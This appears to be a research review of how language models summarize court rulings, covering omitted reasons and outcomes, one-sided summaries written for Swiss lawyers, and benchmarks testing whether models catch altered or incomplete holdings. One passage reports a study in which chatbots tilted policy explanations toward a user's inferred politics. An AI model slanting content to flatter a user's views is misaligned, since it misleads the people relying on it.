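Here p is the role's share of all the arguments in the document. In 100 of the opinions, conclusions had the lowest bias, so the models covered them better than issues and reasons. Conclusions may be shorter, and they usually come near the end of an opinion, which models draw on more often. But the models still covered conclusions better among arguments of similar length, and in opinions with nearly all their arguments at one end.

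The formula favours common roles. When two roles are covered equally, one that makes up a tenth of the arguments gets about four times the bias score of one that makes up half. Elaraby and Litman therefore repeated the analysis without dividing by the logarithm. The preference for conclusions remained, but part of the apparent neglect of background claims in the papers disappeared.

Losing the reasons matters most to a lawyer who wants to apply the ruling to another case, because they often contain its limits.

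### Prompts and newer models

Simply asking for the key arguments did little. Elaraby and Litman tried this with four of the models. On the opinions, Qwen2.5 7B improved from 0.676 to 0.703 and the 3B version gained less than 0.01, while both Llama models got slightly worse. All four models got worse on the papers.

A more detailed prompt worked better in a later study, *Improving Argument Saliency Coverage in Small LLMs for Long Legal Opinion Summarization* (Elaraby, Elhady and Litman, 2026). The researchers defined the three legal roles for the model. They told it to list every argument as an issue, a reason and a conclusion, starting with the most decisive argument, and then write the summary from the list. The table shows the scores on the same 1,049 opinions.

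| Model | Plain request | Arguments listed first |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 0.6B | 0.408 | 0.578 |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 0.522 | 0.624 |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.631 | 0.679 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.658 | 0.698 |

The gain was smaller for the larger models, so it might be smaller still for the leading ones. Argument-aware training can raise coverage further.

In the same study, published in August 2026, GPT-5-mini scored 0.742 and Qwen3 14B scored 0.738 when given a plain request. Even these models lost about a quarter of the argument on average. Their scores are not strictly comparable with those from 2025. Qwen3 8B scored below the older Qwen2.5 7B, and about 12% of its facts counted as wrong, compared with 3% in the earlier study, so the newer scoring may have been stricter. GPT-5-mini was no longer a leading model by December 2026, so it would be worth looking for tests of stronger models.

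CanLII is publishing its own AI summaries. According to the Law Foundation of Ontario's *Leveraging AI for understanding the law* (2026), they are meant to cover current decisions, legislation and historical case law in plain language. Lexum, a legal software company, lists fixed headings for CanLII's summaries of New Brunswick decisions, including legal issues, disposition and reasons. Like the detailed prompt, these headings ensure that a summary addresses each topic, but it can still omit a limit on the court's reasoning.

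### How far to trust the score

Elaraby and Litman compared their score with the ratings of two legal experts, who had rated 90 summaries for coverage on a four-point scale. The experts' agreement was moderate (kappa = 0.46). Elaraby and Litman then removed the three summaries on which the experts differed by more than one point, which raised kappa to 0.605.

With GPT-4o as the judge, the score's rank correlation with the experts' average rating was 0.465 (Kendall's τ). If we ignore ties, the score and the experts ranked two summaries in the same order about 73% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Counting shared words gave a correlation of 0.391, or about 70%. With only 87 summaries, this difference could be due to chance. Removing the summaries the experts disagreed on probably made the task easier.

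The score is more useful for comparing models over hundreds of opinions than for judging a single summary. GPT-4o and the DeepSeek judge ranked the eight models in almost the same order on the legal opinions (τ = 0.94). The verdicts on a single summary can be badly wrong, as a custody ruling from Nova Scotia shows.

The court gave custody to the mother. It accepted that the father was retired and might have more time for the children, but held that this did not outweigh the other factors. Elaraby and colleagues published three summaries of the ruling by versions of Qwen3 0.6B, with the evaluator's verdict on each of 13 facts. The summaries scored 0.25, 0.45 and 0.70.

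The two lower-scoring summaries omitted the limiting fact, that the father's extra time did not outweigh the other factors. The judge scoring the summaries credited the best one with this fact, but the passage it accepted only gives the father access on alternate weekends. It also accepted a statement that he "has spent considerable time with the children" as a match for the fact that he *might* have more time. Without these two matches, the best summary's score would fall from 0.70 to 0.53, and none of the three summaries would report how the court weighed the point in the father's favour. The scoring judge also credited the middle summary with the award of custody to the mother, although that summary only stated that the trial judge had determined custody.

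The line between missing and wrong facts isn't firm either. One of the computer graphics papers stated that its method needed "only slightly more" resources to run than an older one. The summary called the resource use "minimal", and the judge marked the fact as missing. A summary of another paper kept a claim about a new method but dropped the remark that an earlier method lacked the same property. The judge marked this fact "not factual", although both summaries had dropped a comparison.

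### Whole case files

A court opinion is only one document in a lawsuit, so a model summarizing the whole file can miss more. *Gavel* tested 12 models from 2025 or earlier, including GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.1, on the files of 100 US civil rights cases. The prompt defined 26 items to include, such as the filing date, the rulings and the terms of any settlement.

Gemini 2.5 Pro did best, but covered only 55.3% of the details in the expert-written summaries. Of the details it gave, 66.6% matched the experts'. Some of the rest may have been true, since any detail the experts had left out counted against the model. Its combined score for coverage and matching was about 10% lower on files about 16 times as long as the shortest ones.

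The models were good at reporting filing dates and judges' names but left out most settlement terms. On a scale from 0 to 1, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored at most 0.12 on each of the three settlement items. Settlement terms set the conditions on which a case ends, so they may matter to the parties more than anything else in the file. Only eight of the 100 cases had settlement terms, so these scores are rough.

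Part of the loss comes from brevity. For the longest files, the experts wrote about 1,200 words, while most of the leading models wrote 500 to 800. When models read a file in pieces and filled in the checklist as they went, they captured 28 percentage points more of the details than the five best models' summaries did. This approach also added errors, because a wrong entry from one piece often stayed in the final checklist.

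Omission was also a leading weakness of 13 models on Korean rulings in *TriBench-Ko* (2026), which tests whether models notice faults in ready-made statements.

### Risk in sentencing remarks

In the UK, judges explain their sentences in sentencing remarks. If a summary of the remarks omits a fact about public safety, a probation officer who reads only the summary could underestimate the danger an offender poses. *Evaluating LLM summarisation in high-risk, public-sector contexts* tests whether LLM summaries keep such facts. The project's results are undated and change as the work continues, but the newest models they cover are from 2025.

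Six models summarized shoplifting and terrorism cases. The project checked the summaries for expected facts by exact match and by a similarity score with a threshold of 0.85. The table gives the percentage of these facts that each model's summaries included.

| Model | Shoplifting, exact match | Terrorism, exact match | Terrorism, similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 95.4 | 93.7 | 80.7 |
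| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 96.9 | 92.4 | 79.5 |
| Grok 3 mini | 99.9 | 92.4 | 81.2 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 94.1 | 86.0 | 73.3 |
| GPT-4o mini | 92.6 | 71.8 | 60.6 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 77.1 | 69.4 | 67.8 |

By exact match, the summaries included 92.7% of the facts in shoplifting cases and 84.3% in terrorism cases. The project reports an odds ratio of 0.4 and describes terrorism summaries as "about 40% as likely" to include a given fact, but the ratio of the two percentages is 0.91. For someone worried about omissions, the share of missing facts is more useful, and it was more than twice as high in terrorism cases (15.7%) as in shoplifting cases (7.3%). If a case had ten important facts and the losses were independent, a summary would keep all ten about 47% of the time for shoplifting and 18% for terrorism.

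The similarity test found fewer facts in the terrorism summaries than exact matching did, 73.8% overall, even though a looser test should accept everything that an exact match accepts. The two methods may have compared different pieces of text, or one of them may contain an error. All six models did worse on terrorism by both methods, so the direction of that difference is more reliable than its size.

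The project has not established why summaries of terrorism cases leave out more. Its statistical model allows for differences between individual cases, but it doesn't separate the effect of the type of offence from the effects of the length of the remarks or the number of facts in them. Comparing remarks of equal length from shoplifting and terrorism cases would show whether the offence itself makes a difference.

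## Swiss judgments summarized for judges, prosecutors and opposing lawyers

Summaries of Canadian opinions often left out the courts' reasons, and what a summary omits may also depend on who it is for. In *Modeling Motivated Reasoning in Law*, Cho, Hoyle and Hermstrüwer (2025) had two models summarize 200 decisions of the Swiss Federal Supreme Court for readers with different roles. Summaries for lawyers representing one side contained fewer facts than summaries for judges. Legally trained readers noticed the slant, but the study's numerical measure of slant barely detected it.

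The models were OpenAI's o1 and Llama 3.3 70B, both from 2024 and far weaker than those in use in December 2026. Half of the decisions concerned criminal law and half private law, which covers disputes between people or companies. Each model wrote four summaries of every decision, 1,600 in total.

| Reader | What the prompt asked for |
|---|---|
| No role | A summary of the judgment, with no further instructions |
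| Judge | The facts, then the legal arguments, for someone who must decide impartially |
| Prosecutor | The same, for someone who must consider facts for and against the defendant |
| Defence lawyer | Arguments that would help a client in the defendant's position, facts that support them, and answers to likely counterarguments |
| Lawyer for the appellant or the respondent (private law) | The same, for a client in that party's position |

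The appellant is the party who brought the appeal. The prompts reflect professional duties in Switzerland, where prosecutors must also investigate facts that help the defendant and private lawyers must advance their clients' interests.

### Bias scores by role

In a preliminary test, o1 wrote three summaries of each decision for each role. Another model, o3-mini, compared them with expert summaries from the law blog *Swissblawg*. It listed the legal points that o1 had left out and gave each summary a bias score from 0 to 10. Repeated summaries for the same role got similar scores.

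| Summary written for | Bias score | Difference from judge |
|---|---|---|
| Judge | 6.48 | – |
| Prosecutor | 6.63 | +0.15 |
| Defence lawyer | 6.96 | +0.48 |
| Appellant's lawyer | 6.99 | +0.50 |
| Respondent's lawyer | 7.05 | +0.57 |

All four differences are statistically significant but small compared with the baseline. A summary for an impartial judge scored almost 6.5, so most of the score probably reflects ordinary omissions. The judges' summaries averaged about 390 words and the blog's about 470. The prompt also described each summary to o3-mini as "tailored to support" its reader, which may have made it more likely to find bias. Cho and colleagues did not score the no-role summaries in this test.

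### The favourability score

The main test has four steps:

1. A model extracts the relevant facts from the decision and, separately, the legal reasoning.
2. A model labels each item favourable, unfavourable or neutral to one party, which is the defendant in criminal cases and the appellant in private ones.
3. A model judge checks whether the summary includes each item.
4. The score is the share of favourable items included minus the share of unfavourable items included.

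Suppose a decision contains ten facts that favour the defendant and ten that don't.

| Summary | Favourable facts included | Unfavourable facts included | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 | 5 | 0.8 − 0.5 = 0.3 |
| B | 4 | 7 | 0.4 − 0.7 = −0.3 |
| C | 9 | 9 | 0.9 − 0.9 = 0 |
| D | 2 | 2 | 0.2 − 0.2 = 0 |

Summary A favours the defendant and Summary B favours the prosecution. C and D get the same score although D leaves out most of the case, so readers have to consider the score together with the total share of facts included.

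The next table gives the study's average scores. The first number in each cell is based on GPT-4o's labels, and the second on a DeepSeek model's.

| Written for | Criminal: facts | Criminal: reasoning | Private: facts | Private: reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No role | 0.047, 0.048 | −0.044, −0.061 | 0.032, −0.040 | −0.110, −0.094 |
| Judge | 0.026, 0.030 | −0.071, −0.097 | 0.021, 0.013 | −0.067, −0.067 |
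| Prosecutor | 0.001, 0.019 | −0.093, −0.105 | – | – |
| Defence lawyer | 0.012, 0.041 | −0.025, −0.036 | – | – |
| Appellant's lawyer | – | – | 0.022, −0.019 | −0.035, −0.049 |
| Respondent's lawyer | – | – | 0.006, −0.044 | −0.041, −0.025 |
| *Swissblawg* | 0.012, 0.041 | −0.037, −0.062 | 0.001, −0.046 | −0.014, −0.031 |

The scores for facts don't support Cho and colleagues' description of the patterns in criminal law as strong and consistent. In the invented case, one extra favourable fact would raise the score by 0.1, so 0.012 corresponds to about an eighth of a fact. The defence lawyer's summaries got the same scores for facts as the neutral blog, and the no-role summaries favoured the defendant slightly more than either.

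The reasoning scores in criminal cases fit the claim better. Under both sets of labels, the defence lawyer's summaries scored about 0.07 higher than the prosecutor's, which is the expected direction. However, the scores for a single role varied by about as much between combinations of models. In private law, the two sets of labels give different results for which lawyer's summaries included more of the reasoning that helped the appellant.

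All the reasoning scores are negative, but this doesn't necessarily mean bias. The prosecution won 57% of the criminal cases and the respondent won 64% of the private ones. A fair summary of a failed appeal concentrates on why it failed, and most of those reasons are unfavourable to the appellant. The blog is therefore a better reference point than zero.

Labelling errors could also hide a real slant. If the labelling model swapped "favourable" and "unfavourable" for a random fifth of the facts in each group, summary A's expected score would fall from 0.3 to 0.18. The researchers had lawyers rate whole summaries but did not report a human check of the individual labels. GPT-4o also judged summaries by o1, another OpenAI model, which could introduce bias, though using DeepSeek as a judge too reduces that risk somewhat.

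### Fewer facts in longer summaries

Summaries for lawyers who represent one side included a smaller share of the decision's facts than summaries for judges or for no particular reader. How much of the reasoning the summaries included varied between models, with no consistent order by role.

The summaries for lawyers were the longest, so brevity does not explain the missing facts. The table gives the average length and the share of each summary's text that matched the decision's wording.

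| Written for | o1: words | o1: match | Llama: words | Llama: match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No role | 359 | 81% | 264 | 89% |
| Judge | 389 | 80% | 319 | 93% |
| Prosecutor | 425 | 77% | 319 | 91% |
| Defence lawyer | 670 | 64% | 363 | 80% |
| Appellant's lawyer | 717 | 68% | 368 | 84% |
| Respondent's lawyer | 706 | 68% | 365 | 85% |

o1 wrote summaries about twice as long for a private-law lawyer as for a reader with no specified role. Much of the extra space went to arguments and rebuttals, which partly explains the lower match with the decision. Some of the unmatched text is harmless paraphrase and some is new material. The favourability test can't detect new material because it checks only for items in the decision.

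The difference in length still makes the roles hard to compare. A 700-word summary may contain few facts mainly because it is a different kind of document, rather than because the model chose facts differently. Using the same word limit and headings for every role would have made the comparison cleaner.

### Ratings by trained lawyers

Three people with Swiss legal training read ten of the decisions, five from each field. They rated nine summaries of each decision, four by each model and the one from *Swissblawg*. They too found fewer facts in the summaries for lawyers who represent one side. Their ratings were moderately reliable (0.61 for facts and 0.57 for reasoning), but with only ten decisions, both 95% confidence intervals run from below zero to about 0.9.

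The slant was much larger in the raters' judgments than in the favourability score. They judged all of o1's summaries for defence lawyers to be favourable to the defence, compared with less than 20% of its summaries for prosecutors. These percentages come from only five criminal cases. Agreement on favourability was moderate in criminal law (kappa = 0.47) and lower in private law (0.28), where the pattern was also more mixed.

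Cho and colleagues treat the human ratings as confirmation of the automatic scores. The two point in broadly the same direction, but the ratings differ between nearly all and nearly none, which is hard to reconcile with a difference of a few hundredths in the scores. The most likely explanation is that people respond to how a summary presents a fact, while the score measures only whether the fact is included. A summary could include every unfavourable fact with an argument against each one, and its score would still be 0.

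### A missed deadline and a noisy office

In one of the published examples, a man stayed in Switzerland after his residence permit expired because, he said, the renewal of his Serbian passport had been delayed. The police arrested him in January 2006, told him he would be reported for illegal residence, and deported him. That September an authority sentenced him to 30 days in prison and announced the sentence in an official gazette. He returned in 2011, was jailed, and asked for a new chance to object.

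The court refused because he should have expected a decision and arranged to hear about it. It conceded that the authorities could have advised him to leave an address, and that this would have been desirable. None of the six summaries written for a judge, a prosecutor or no particular reader mentions this concession.

Both defence summaries mention it, but neither reports that the man lost. They present the court's reasons as arguments the prosecution might make, then argue against them. A check for legal reasoning could count those reasons as included, even though a reader wouldn't learn that the court had accepted them. The o1 version also suggests that the man had no fixed home, which isn't in the decision.

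The other published example is about a company that rented an office after hearing a loud noise there. The landlord's agent blamed the ventilation and expected to solve the problem within days. The noise actually came from a badly installed MRI scanner, and the repair would be disruptive and might not work. The court ruled that, because of this fundamental mistake about the noise, the lease did not bind the tenant. o1's summary for the landlord's lawyer omits that the landlord lost, while its summary for the tenant's lawyer reports the ruling. Llama argued the *tenant's* case in its summary for the landlord's lawyer, so it did not always adopt the role it was given.

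Two examples are too few to show how often summaries omit the result. But for a lawyer preparing a similar case, omitting the result would be far more serious than omitting a few facts, and the favourability score doesn't weight a missing result more heavily than other omissions.

### Obedience or bias?

An advocate's summary is supposed to favor the client. In the prompts for these lawyers, the task was to give helpful arguments and the facts that support them, while in those for judges and prosecutors it was to give the facts. Leaving other facts out of the lawyers' summaries was therefore partly following instructions. Because the role and the task changed together, the study cannot separate their effects. A better test would use the same request for every reader and change only a statement such as "I represent the defendant."

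The balancing instructions are hard to assess for a similar reason. Prosecutors' summaries had bias scores close to those of judges' summaries. An instruction to consider both sides should have that result, but the researchers never removed the instruction, so its effect is unknown. The advocates' version, which told the model to answer counterarguments, brought opposing points into the published examples, though mainly as points to rebut. The study shows that a slant can remain despite such instructions, but not how much larger it would have been without them.

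A lawyer who asks for one side's arguments knows the answer will be one-sided. The finding would matter more if a model guessed the reader's side and slanted an apparently neutral summary to match. Cho and colleagues call this "stakeholder drift bias" and warn of it, but they did not test it, because every prompt either stated the reader's role or gave no clue about it.

Some evidence comes from other tasks. Jain, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, collected two weeks of chatbot conversations from 38 people and had Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4.1 Mini explain possible government policies with and without those conversations as context. The conversations brought the explanations closer to a person's politics only when the model could infer that person's views accurately, and then by about 0.25 to 0.5 points on a four-point scale. This task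 differs from summarizing, where the source text could constrain what the models write.

*DLawBench* (Zhang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) tested 26 newer models as lawyers who interview a simulated client and write a legal analysis. In one dispute over performance pay, Claude Opus 4.6 covered 95% of the facts, and the interview supported every claim in its analysis. But it adopted the client's theory of underpayment without first checking whether the client had a right to the bonus, so it treated only 10% of the facts as the court record required. The analysis was unbalanced even though it was completely faithful to its one-sided source. Here too, the client had openly taken a side, so the case doesn't test inference from hidden clues.

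### Summaries for no particular reader

The summaries requested without a role best show what an ordinary request produces. They did not consistently favour one party. In criminal cases, the facts they included leaned slightly towards the defendant, and the reasoning leaned slightly towards the prosecution.

The models' largest slant was in private law, where they included more of the reasoning that hurt the appellant. The scores were −0.110 and −0.094, compared with −0.014 and −0.031 for *Swissblawg*. With ten arguments on each side, that is a difference of about one argument. Since respondents won most of these cases, the models may have kept the reasons that decided the case and dropped the loser's better points, as they did with the concession about the address. Scoring successful and failed appeals separately would test this.

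A summary written without an assigned role can also make a ruling sound firmer than it is, without favoring either side. Llama's no-role summary of the lease case reports that the court considered a 30% rent reduction justified. The landlord had not disputed the size of the reduction, and the court declined to examine the objection to any reduction because the landlord had not argued it properly. The summary also states that the noise could not be fixed, although the decision describes the outcome of repairs as uncertain.

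Studies of political texts give mixed results for ordinary requests. *AI-Powered Browsers Are Broadly Accurate News Summarizers That Reduce Political Bias* (2026) found that 94.7% of 8,381 neutral news articles received neutral summaries, and that about three in ten politically slanted articles received less slanted summaries. But when models had to combine equal numbers of left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning articles, *When Bigger Isn't Better* (2026) found that only 4% to 22% of the output was centrist, compared with 33% for an even split. The direction of the slant depended on the model family, with smaller Qwen2.5 models leaning left and Gemma 3 models leaning right. *Fair Representation in Parliamentary Summaries* (2025) found that in summaries of European Parliament debates, a speaker's chance of being left out depended on speaking order, language and party.

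Like the balanced set of articles, a judgment contains arguments from both sides. But it also states which arguments won, so there is an obvious non-political explanation if a model's summary favours some of them.

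## Whether models notice an altered or incomplete holding

A lawyer could guard against slanted or incomplete summaries by having a second model check each statement against the ruling. Researchers test such checkers by altering a correct legal statement or cutting part of it, then counting how often a model flags the change. In tests from 2026, models nearly always detected a changed limit when given the relevant passage, but they missed many more misstated holdings when they had to find the opinion themselves. When a summary was correct but incomplete, they did little better than guessing.

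### Holdings with altered limits

For *Who Checks the Citations?*, Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026) built a set of 1,300 short legal texts to test whether AI systems can find false citations. A thousand are excerpts from 245 briefs (written arguments to a court) that lawyers filed in US appeal courts between 2012 and 2021, before language models were in common use. Half of these excerpts contain planted errors. The other 300 texts are holdings that older models wrote for an earlier study. Liu and colleagues checked all 300 against a commercial legal database and found 42 correct.

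The planted errors include invented citations, wrong case names, wrong page numbers, slightly altered quotations and misrepresented holdings. To misrepresent a holding, Liu and colleagues gave a language model, Qwen3-32B, a sentence from a brief and told it to broaden the holding by removing a limiting phrase, or to narrow it by adding one if the sentence had none.

One published example concerns retaliatory discharge, which means firing a worker as punishment, for instance for reporting a crime:

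- **Before:** "These rules cannot support a claim for retaliatory discharge."
- **After:** "Any private policies cannot support a claim for retaliatory discharge under Kansas law."

The new version is broader because it says "any private policies" instead of "these rules", but it now covers only Kansas.

Some of the seven strategies offered in the prompt do more than change a limit. The model could reverse who has to prove a point, make a mandatory rule optional, or attach a rule to the wrong stage of a case. One of the prompt's examples moves a rule about police use of deadly force from the Fourth Amendment to the Eighth, which is a legal error rather than a lost qualification. Liu and colleagues don't give separate results for each strategy.

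A senior expert on the team reviewed 40 of the misrepresented holdings and agreed with 95% of the labels. The rest were borderline.

### Detection rates by type of error

Most of the systems were agents that could take up to 30 steps per text. They could look up a citation in CourtListener, a free database of US court opinions, then open the opinion and search it. They could also search the web. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, used its own set-up with access to the same database. The table shows the percentage of errors that each system found in the 390 texts kept for testing.

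| System | Invented citation | Wrong case name | Wrong page | Altered quotation | Misrepresented holding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 52.8 | 95.2 | 83.2 |
| Claude Code with Opus 4.8 | 93.5 | 83.8 | 3.6 | 71.7 | 66.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 100.0 | 100.0 | 18.9 | 78.6 | 60.3 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 83.9 | 84.2 | 26.4 | 42.9 | 51.1 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 100.0 | 96.5 | 50.9 | 64.3 | 48.9 |
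| Qwen3-8B | 58.1 | 49.1 | 18.9 | 31.0 | 45.8 |

Stronger models were in use by December 2026, so newer results are worth looking for. Liu and colleagues had published slightly different figures in May 2026, including 84.0% for GPT-5 on misrepresented holdings.

In *Can AI reduce burdens on courts by automatically verifying citations?*, Liu and colleagues report that every system detected invented citations more often than misrepresented holdings, by 12 to 51 percentage points. They explain that a database lookup can expose an invented citation, but detecting a misrepresented holding requires access to the opinion. GPT-5 spent about 39% of its steps searching or reading opinions it had already opened, compared with about 19% for Qwen3-8B.

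The invented citations were also unusually easy to detect, because Liu and colleagues used series of law reports that don't exist, such as "Cal. Rptr. 4th". Invented citations in real filings may well use genuine series, so the true gap between the two kinds of error could be smaller.

The figures for misrepresented holdings mix two kinds of error. The full set has 416 such holdings, and 258 of them come from the older models' answers, which leaves only 158 that Liu and colleagues planted. If the test texts have the same mix, GPT-5's 83.2% is compatible with any detection rate from 56% to 100% on the planted ones:

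Lowest rate on planted holdings = (0.832 − 0.620) / 0.380 = 0.56

Here 0.620 is the share written by older models, and 0.380 is the share that was planted. The lowest rate assumes that GPT-5 found every error the older models made.

The agents' instructions may also have lowered the rates. They define a false citation as one that is invented, misquoted or linked to the wrong page. Elsewhere they tell the agent to verify holdings, but they never explain that a missing or added limit counts as an error.

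### False alarms

A system can reach a 100% detection rate by flagging every passage, so the middle column of numbers below gives the percentage of flagged passages that were real errors. The last column gives the percentage that each system wrongly flagged out of 132 genuine citations that a CourtListener search did not find.

| System | Errors found | Flags that were correct | Genuine citations flagged |
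|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 84.4 | 40.8 | 25.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 66.9 | 16.9 | 65.9 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 65.0 | 28.9 | 62.1 |
| Claude Code with Opus 4.8 | 62.8 | 76.1 | 10.9 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 55.1 | 21.1 | 40.9 |
| Qwen3-8B | 41.1 | 12.0 | 46.2 |

GPT-5 found the most errors, but about six in ten of its flags were false alarms, compared with a quarter of Claude Code's. A lawyer checking a single brief before filing might accept GPT-5's false alarms, while a court clerk screening hundreds of briefs would probably prefer Claude Code.

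The systems did not label the type of error they had found, so there are no false alarm rates by type. That omits how often a system rejects a *correct* holding, which matters most here because a system that rejected every holding would score 100% in the last column of the first table.

Some of the false alarms may have been right. The answer key generally treats the original sentences as correct, but advocates wrote the briefs and may have stretched a holding to help a client. When Liu and colleagues reviewed GPT-5's apparent false alarms about citations, names and quotations, they found more than ten mistakes in the original briefs. They did not review its false alarms about holdings in the same way.

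### When the model already has the passage

Models do much better when they don't have to search. The benchmark *When Citations Mislead?* (October 2026) tests whether models can tell that a legal claim contradicts a text they have been given. Average accuracy was 97% when the claim contradicted the scope of the text, and 86% when it swapped one legal authority for another. GPT-OSS 120B scored 93% on scope, but it found only 51.1% of the misrepresented holdings in the briefs.

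This comparison is rough because the two tests use different errors, but it suggests that much of the difficulty is in finding and reading the right part of an opinion. Anyone using a model to check a summary should therefore give it the full ruling and, if possible, point it to the relevant pages.

Supplying the text helps less when something is missing. On the same benchmark, models were much worse at recognizing when a text gave no support for a claim than when it contradicted the claim.

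### Incomplete summaries of Korean rulings

*TriBench-Ko* tests the opposite case, in which the summary omits something from the ruling. It evaluates 13 models on 1,414 true-or-false items based on Korean court decisions. In the summary task, a model reads a decision and a ready-made summary, then accepts or rejects the summary.

An annotator wrote the items, and three attorneys reviewed them. For an omission item, the annotator removed one or more legally essential parts from a correct summary. For a hallucination item, the annotator added an invented case number, statute or fact in the format of a real one.

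The next table gives scores for all four tasks in the benchmark, which also covers finding relevant precedents, identifying legal issues and analysing evidence. The score runs from 0 to 1 and weights acceptances and rejections equally. Guessing at random would score about 0.5, and accepting everything would score about 0.33.

| What the item tests | GPT-5.4 | Average of 13 models |
|---|---|---|
| Invented content | 0.933 | 0.715 |
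| Omitted content | 0.533 | 0.450 |
| A wrongly applied statute | 0.822 | 0.592 |
| Same answer after a change of gender, nationality or status | 0.845 | 0.696 |
| Same answer to a leading question | 0.830 | 0.645 |
| Same answer to a reworded question | 0.923 | 0.662 |
| Same answer when asked five times | 0.920 | 0.663 |
| A statement that oversteps into the judge's role | 0.877 | 0.671 |

Omission was the hardest category for GPT-5.4 and for the average model. The precedent task lowers the omission average because models did far worse than chance there, but they also did poorly on summaries alone. The 13 models were right on 60.0% of the 55 summary omission items, and always giving the more common answer would have scored 58.2%, a difference of one item. On summaries with invented content, the models were right 86.3% of the time.

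A tendency to accept statements explains some of the failures. A.X 3.1 Light, a small Korean model, accepted every statement in the benchmark, and Llama 3.1 8B accepted 97%. GPT-5.4 accepted only about half, so this tendency does not explain its low omission score. Midm 2.0, another Korean model, had the best omission score, 0.614, and rejected statements more often than any other model.

The wording of the questions may be a bigger problem. The published prompts contain questions about whether a summary is "accurate" or "appropriate", but none about whether it is complete. A careful person could call an incomplete summary accurate. The models also had to answer with one word, so they could not list the main points of the ruling and check the summary for each one, a method that helped model judges find missing facts in medical notes. The test therefore shows that models rarely object to an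 incomplete summary when they aren't asked about completeness, but a better prompt might get better results.

Most of the 13 models are small, and all are older than the leading models of December 2026.

### A mortgage signed without understanding

*TriBench-Ko* includes an October 2002 ruling by the Supreme Court of Korea on a mortgage contract. The signer had had a low IQ since childhood and no regular schooling. The Court held that the contract was void because the signer lacked the capacity to make such a decision. It rejected the appeal court's reasoning and sent the case back. It also explained why appearing in person and signing did not prove that the signer understood the contract, and noted that the signer's court filing remained procedurally valid.

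Qwen3.5-9B accepted a summary that correctly reported that the contract was void for lack of capacity but omitted the appeal court's reasoning, the Supreme Court's answer to it and the reservation about the filing. A member of the public could still tell who won, but a lender's lawyer would not learn that a signature made in person had failed to save the contract, which could matter a great deal for the lender's other mortgages.

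A.X 3.1 Light accepted a summary of the same ruling that falsely had the Supreme Court agreeing with the appeal court and making capacity depend only on a fixed IQ score. The benchmark paper presents this as an example of a model failing to reject a plausible fabrication. But A.X accepted every other statement too, so its answer is not evidence of how convincing this summary was.

### Partly successful claims

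A checker could also test whether a summary reports the right outcome, provided that it has a label for mixed results. Hu, Kong and colleagues (2026), in *ChJGBench*, use three labels for Chinese civil and administrative cases:

- **Upheld:** the court fully upheld every claim it decided.
- **Partially upheld:** the plaintiff got something, but not everything. This covers a single claim that succeeded in part and several claims with different results.
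- **Rejected:** the court upheld none of the claims.

The benchmark, from November 2026, contains 3,462 judgments, including criminal cases, which have different outcome labels. The models received the background and the facts the court had found, and had to write the court's reasoning and ruling rather than summarize the judgment. Another model, Qwen3-Plus, then assigned an outcome label to each generated ruling. The table shows how well these labels matched the real outcomes for five of the nine models, on a scale from 0 to 1.

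| Model | Civil | Administrative |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 0.828 | 0.852 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.800 | 0.826 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.782 | 0.841 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.780 | 0.825 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 0.685 | 0.744 |

Hu and colleagues don't report how often the models mistook a partial success for a complete one. The overall score can't answer that question, because it averages the F1 scores for the three labels. Suppose two models each write rulings for 300 cases, with 100 cases for each outcome:

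| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Partial successes labelled "upheld" | 45 | 0 |
| Complete successes labelled "rejected" | 0 | 24 |
| Failures labelled "upheld" | 0 | 24 |
| F1 for upheld | 0.82 | 0.76 |
| F1 for partially upheld | 0.71 | 1.00 |
| F1 for rejected | 1.00 | 0.76 |
| Average | 0.84 | 0.84 |

Model A and Model B have the same score, even though Model A turns almost half of the partial successes into complete ones and Model B never does. A table of actual outcomes against predicted ones would show the difference.

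The label "partially upheld" is also very broad. If a plaintiff claims 100,000 yuan and the court awards 90,000, a ruling that awards 10,000 still gets the correct label. Hu and colleagues catch such errors with a separate score for payments, which compares the predicted amount *a* with the real amount *b*:

Score = 1 − |a − b| / max(a, b) = 1 − 80,000 / 90,000 = 0.11

For orders that don't involve money, such as cancelling an official decision, the evaluation gives half credit to an order that matches the real one but changes its scope or time limit. Qwen3-Plus and a panel of three legal professionals agreed closely on these comparisons (kappa = 0.89). A few disagreements arose when one version included extra conditions and the other gave only the main order.

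The same labels would work for summaries. A program could label the outcome in the full judgment and in its summary, then flag any pair whose labels differ, much as Windisch did with the conclusions and abstracts of clinical trials.

### What planted errors prove

Researchers who plant errors know how many there are, so they can calculate what share a checker finds. With ordinary summaries, they can't calculate this until experts have compared each summary with its source and counted the missing qualifications. Planting errors also lets researchers control the type of error. For example, *Is this Citation on Point?* (2026) plants citation errors at three levels of difficulty: a different case, another case cited in the same document, and the right case with the wrong page.

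But a planted error may be easier to find than a natural one. Qwen3-32B had instructions to *clearly* misrepresent the law, and the result may clash with the rest of the excerpt. GPT-5 found 58.2% of all the errors in the briefs even without search tools. It could not compare the briefs with the opinions, so it must have relied on its memory, clues in the text or lucky guesses.

Natural errors may also be harder for a model to find because it tends to make them itself. If a model drops "may" because it tends to use firm wording, a similar model may fail to flag the omission. Errors that researchers plant don't necessarily match the ones the checker tends to make.

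In other cases, planted errors may be harder to notice than errors models make themselves. A changed phrase in an otherwise correct sentence is easy to overlook, while a model that states a holding from memory may get the whole rule wrong. Liu and colleagues warn that their results may not carry over to real filings, and they think real verification is at least as hard as their benchmark.

Planted errors are also far more common in these tests than real errors are likely to be in practice, which makes a checker's warnings look more reliable. Suppose a checker finds 80% of altered holdings and wrongly flags 10% of correct ones:

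| Altered holdings per 1,000 | Correct flags | False alarms | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 400 | 50 | 89% |
| 50 | 40 | 95 | 30% |

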